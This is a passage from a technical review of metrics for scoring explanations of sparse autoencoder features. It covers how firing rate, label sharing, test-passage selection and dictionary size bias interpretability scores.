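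Scores are also hard to compare between dictionaries because a larger dictionary usually contains more similar features. In a small dictionary, the explanation "dogs" may only have to distinguish its feature from one for cats, but in a large one it may have to distinguish it from one for puppies. The score would then fall even if the feature and the explanation were the same. That is reasonable if the aim is to pick out one feature from its dictionary, but it doesn't mean that the explanation describes when the feature fires any less accurately.

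McCann also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features with the same label, which needs no new judgements. This penalizes true labels. If "plural nouns" predicted one feature perfectly, its score would drop from 1 to 0.0099, while a unique label that did no better than guessing would keep its 0.5. Rewording the label as "nouns in the plural" for one feature would avoid the penalty without adding any information. Labelling more features would also lower the scores of unchanged explanations.

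Some features should also be expected to share a label, since a model may represent plural nouns in many layers. McCann acknowledges that such repetition can be informative about the model. Counting only features in the same layer and component would remove this objection, though "plural nouns" would still cover between five and six features per location on average. If two features fire on exactly the same text, no accurate description of when they fire can distinguish them. It makes more sense to report the number of features that share a label alongside the detection score than to divide the score by that number.

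### Firing rate and interpretability

Several studies have found that scores vary with how often features fire. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the features, but the metric can also create it. In the table of two faults above, an equally over-broad explanation gets a higher balanced accuracy for a rare feature than for a common one, while an equally careless scorer produces a lower F1. Rare features could therefore appear easier or harder to explain, depending on the metric.

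The choice of test passages can have the same effect. *SAEBench* uses ten random passages and four chosen because the feature fires on them. Suppose recall is 0.7 and the false-alarm rate is 0.02 for every feature. A rare feature fires on none of the ten random passages, and expected accuracy is 0.90. A feature that fires on 30% of passages will also fire on about three of the random ones, which lowers expected accuracy to 0.84 even though the explanation and the scorer are no worse.

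*From What to How* (2025) studied features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It rated each feature's "clarity" from the 20 images that activated it most strongly. Clarity correlated only weakly with firing rate unless the researchers took logarithms, because a few features fire far more often than the rest. Using 20 images for every feature complicates the comparison, because they cover every firing of a feature that fires 20 times but only the strongest 0.02% of firings for one that fires 100,000 times. A feature that fires often could therefore look clear in its top 20 images even if its weaker firings respond to a mixture of things.

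Firing rate may also partly explain why features that reappear in several training runs score better, if those features fire more often. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) scored explanations on 100 firing and 100 silent passages per feature. The mean score was 0.72, and features found in more runs scored higher on average. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, features shared by two kinds of dictionary fired at least two and a half times as often as those that seemed new. A baseline matched for firing rate accounted for a substantial part of the new features' apparent novelty.

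Matching features for firing rate can hide a difference between groups, as *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found. The paper studies a model that predicts protein structures, whose features fire on amino acids. In its test, which uses no explanation, a judge sees four passages on which a feature fires and one "intruder", and has to find the intruder. A first comparison of stable and unstable features, matched for firing rate, found no difference, but the matching had left only features that fire often, and almost none of those were clearly interpretable. In a sample of rarer features, 9 of 17 stable ones passed the test, compared with 8 of 124 unstable ones.

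The later result is not a clean confirmation, because the range of firing rates was chosen with the knowledge that stability helped there. A separate analysis of 12,204 features, using labelled concepts instead of a judge, found a similar advantage for stable features at middle firing rates but no advantage among the fifth of features that fire most often. The judge's scores also had a simpler explanation. A rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder in 36% of trials, compared with 34% for the judge, so the test may mostly have picked out features that fire on a single amino acid, whatever their firing rate.

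A similar property affects scores for language features. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 features by human experts, a language-model agent and EleutherAI's software. They grouped the features by the share of each feature's total activation that fell on its most common token. The best of the three explanations averaged 92% for features where that share was at least half and 77% for features where it was below a tenth. These two groups had only five features each, so the gap is uncertain. But a feature that fires on one word is plausibly easier to describe than one that fires on many, even at the same firing rate. A study that relates scores to firing rate without recording this share could attribute its effect to firing rate.

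Dictionaries of different sizes contain different proportions of rare features. Paulo and colleagues found that about 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature dictionary fired at most 200 times in ten million tokens, compared with 30% in the 131,000-feature dictionary for the same model. Suppose that in both dictionaries, explanations score an average of 0.60 for these rare features and 0.75 for all others. The overall average would then be 0.735 for the smaller dictionary and 0.705 for the larger one, only because the larger one has a higher proportion of rare features.

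Giving each group of firing rates the same weight in both dictionaries removes this difference, but someone has to choose the weights. The unadjusted average is right for a user who will pick features at random. A filter can also hide the difference. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) averages 100 features drawn from those that pass requirements for activation strength and number of contexts. If a tester required more than 200 firings in the example above, both dictionaries would average 0.75, but the averages would leave out 10% of the features in one dictionary and 30% in the other.
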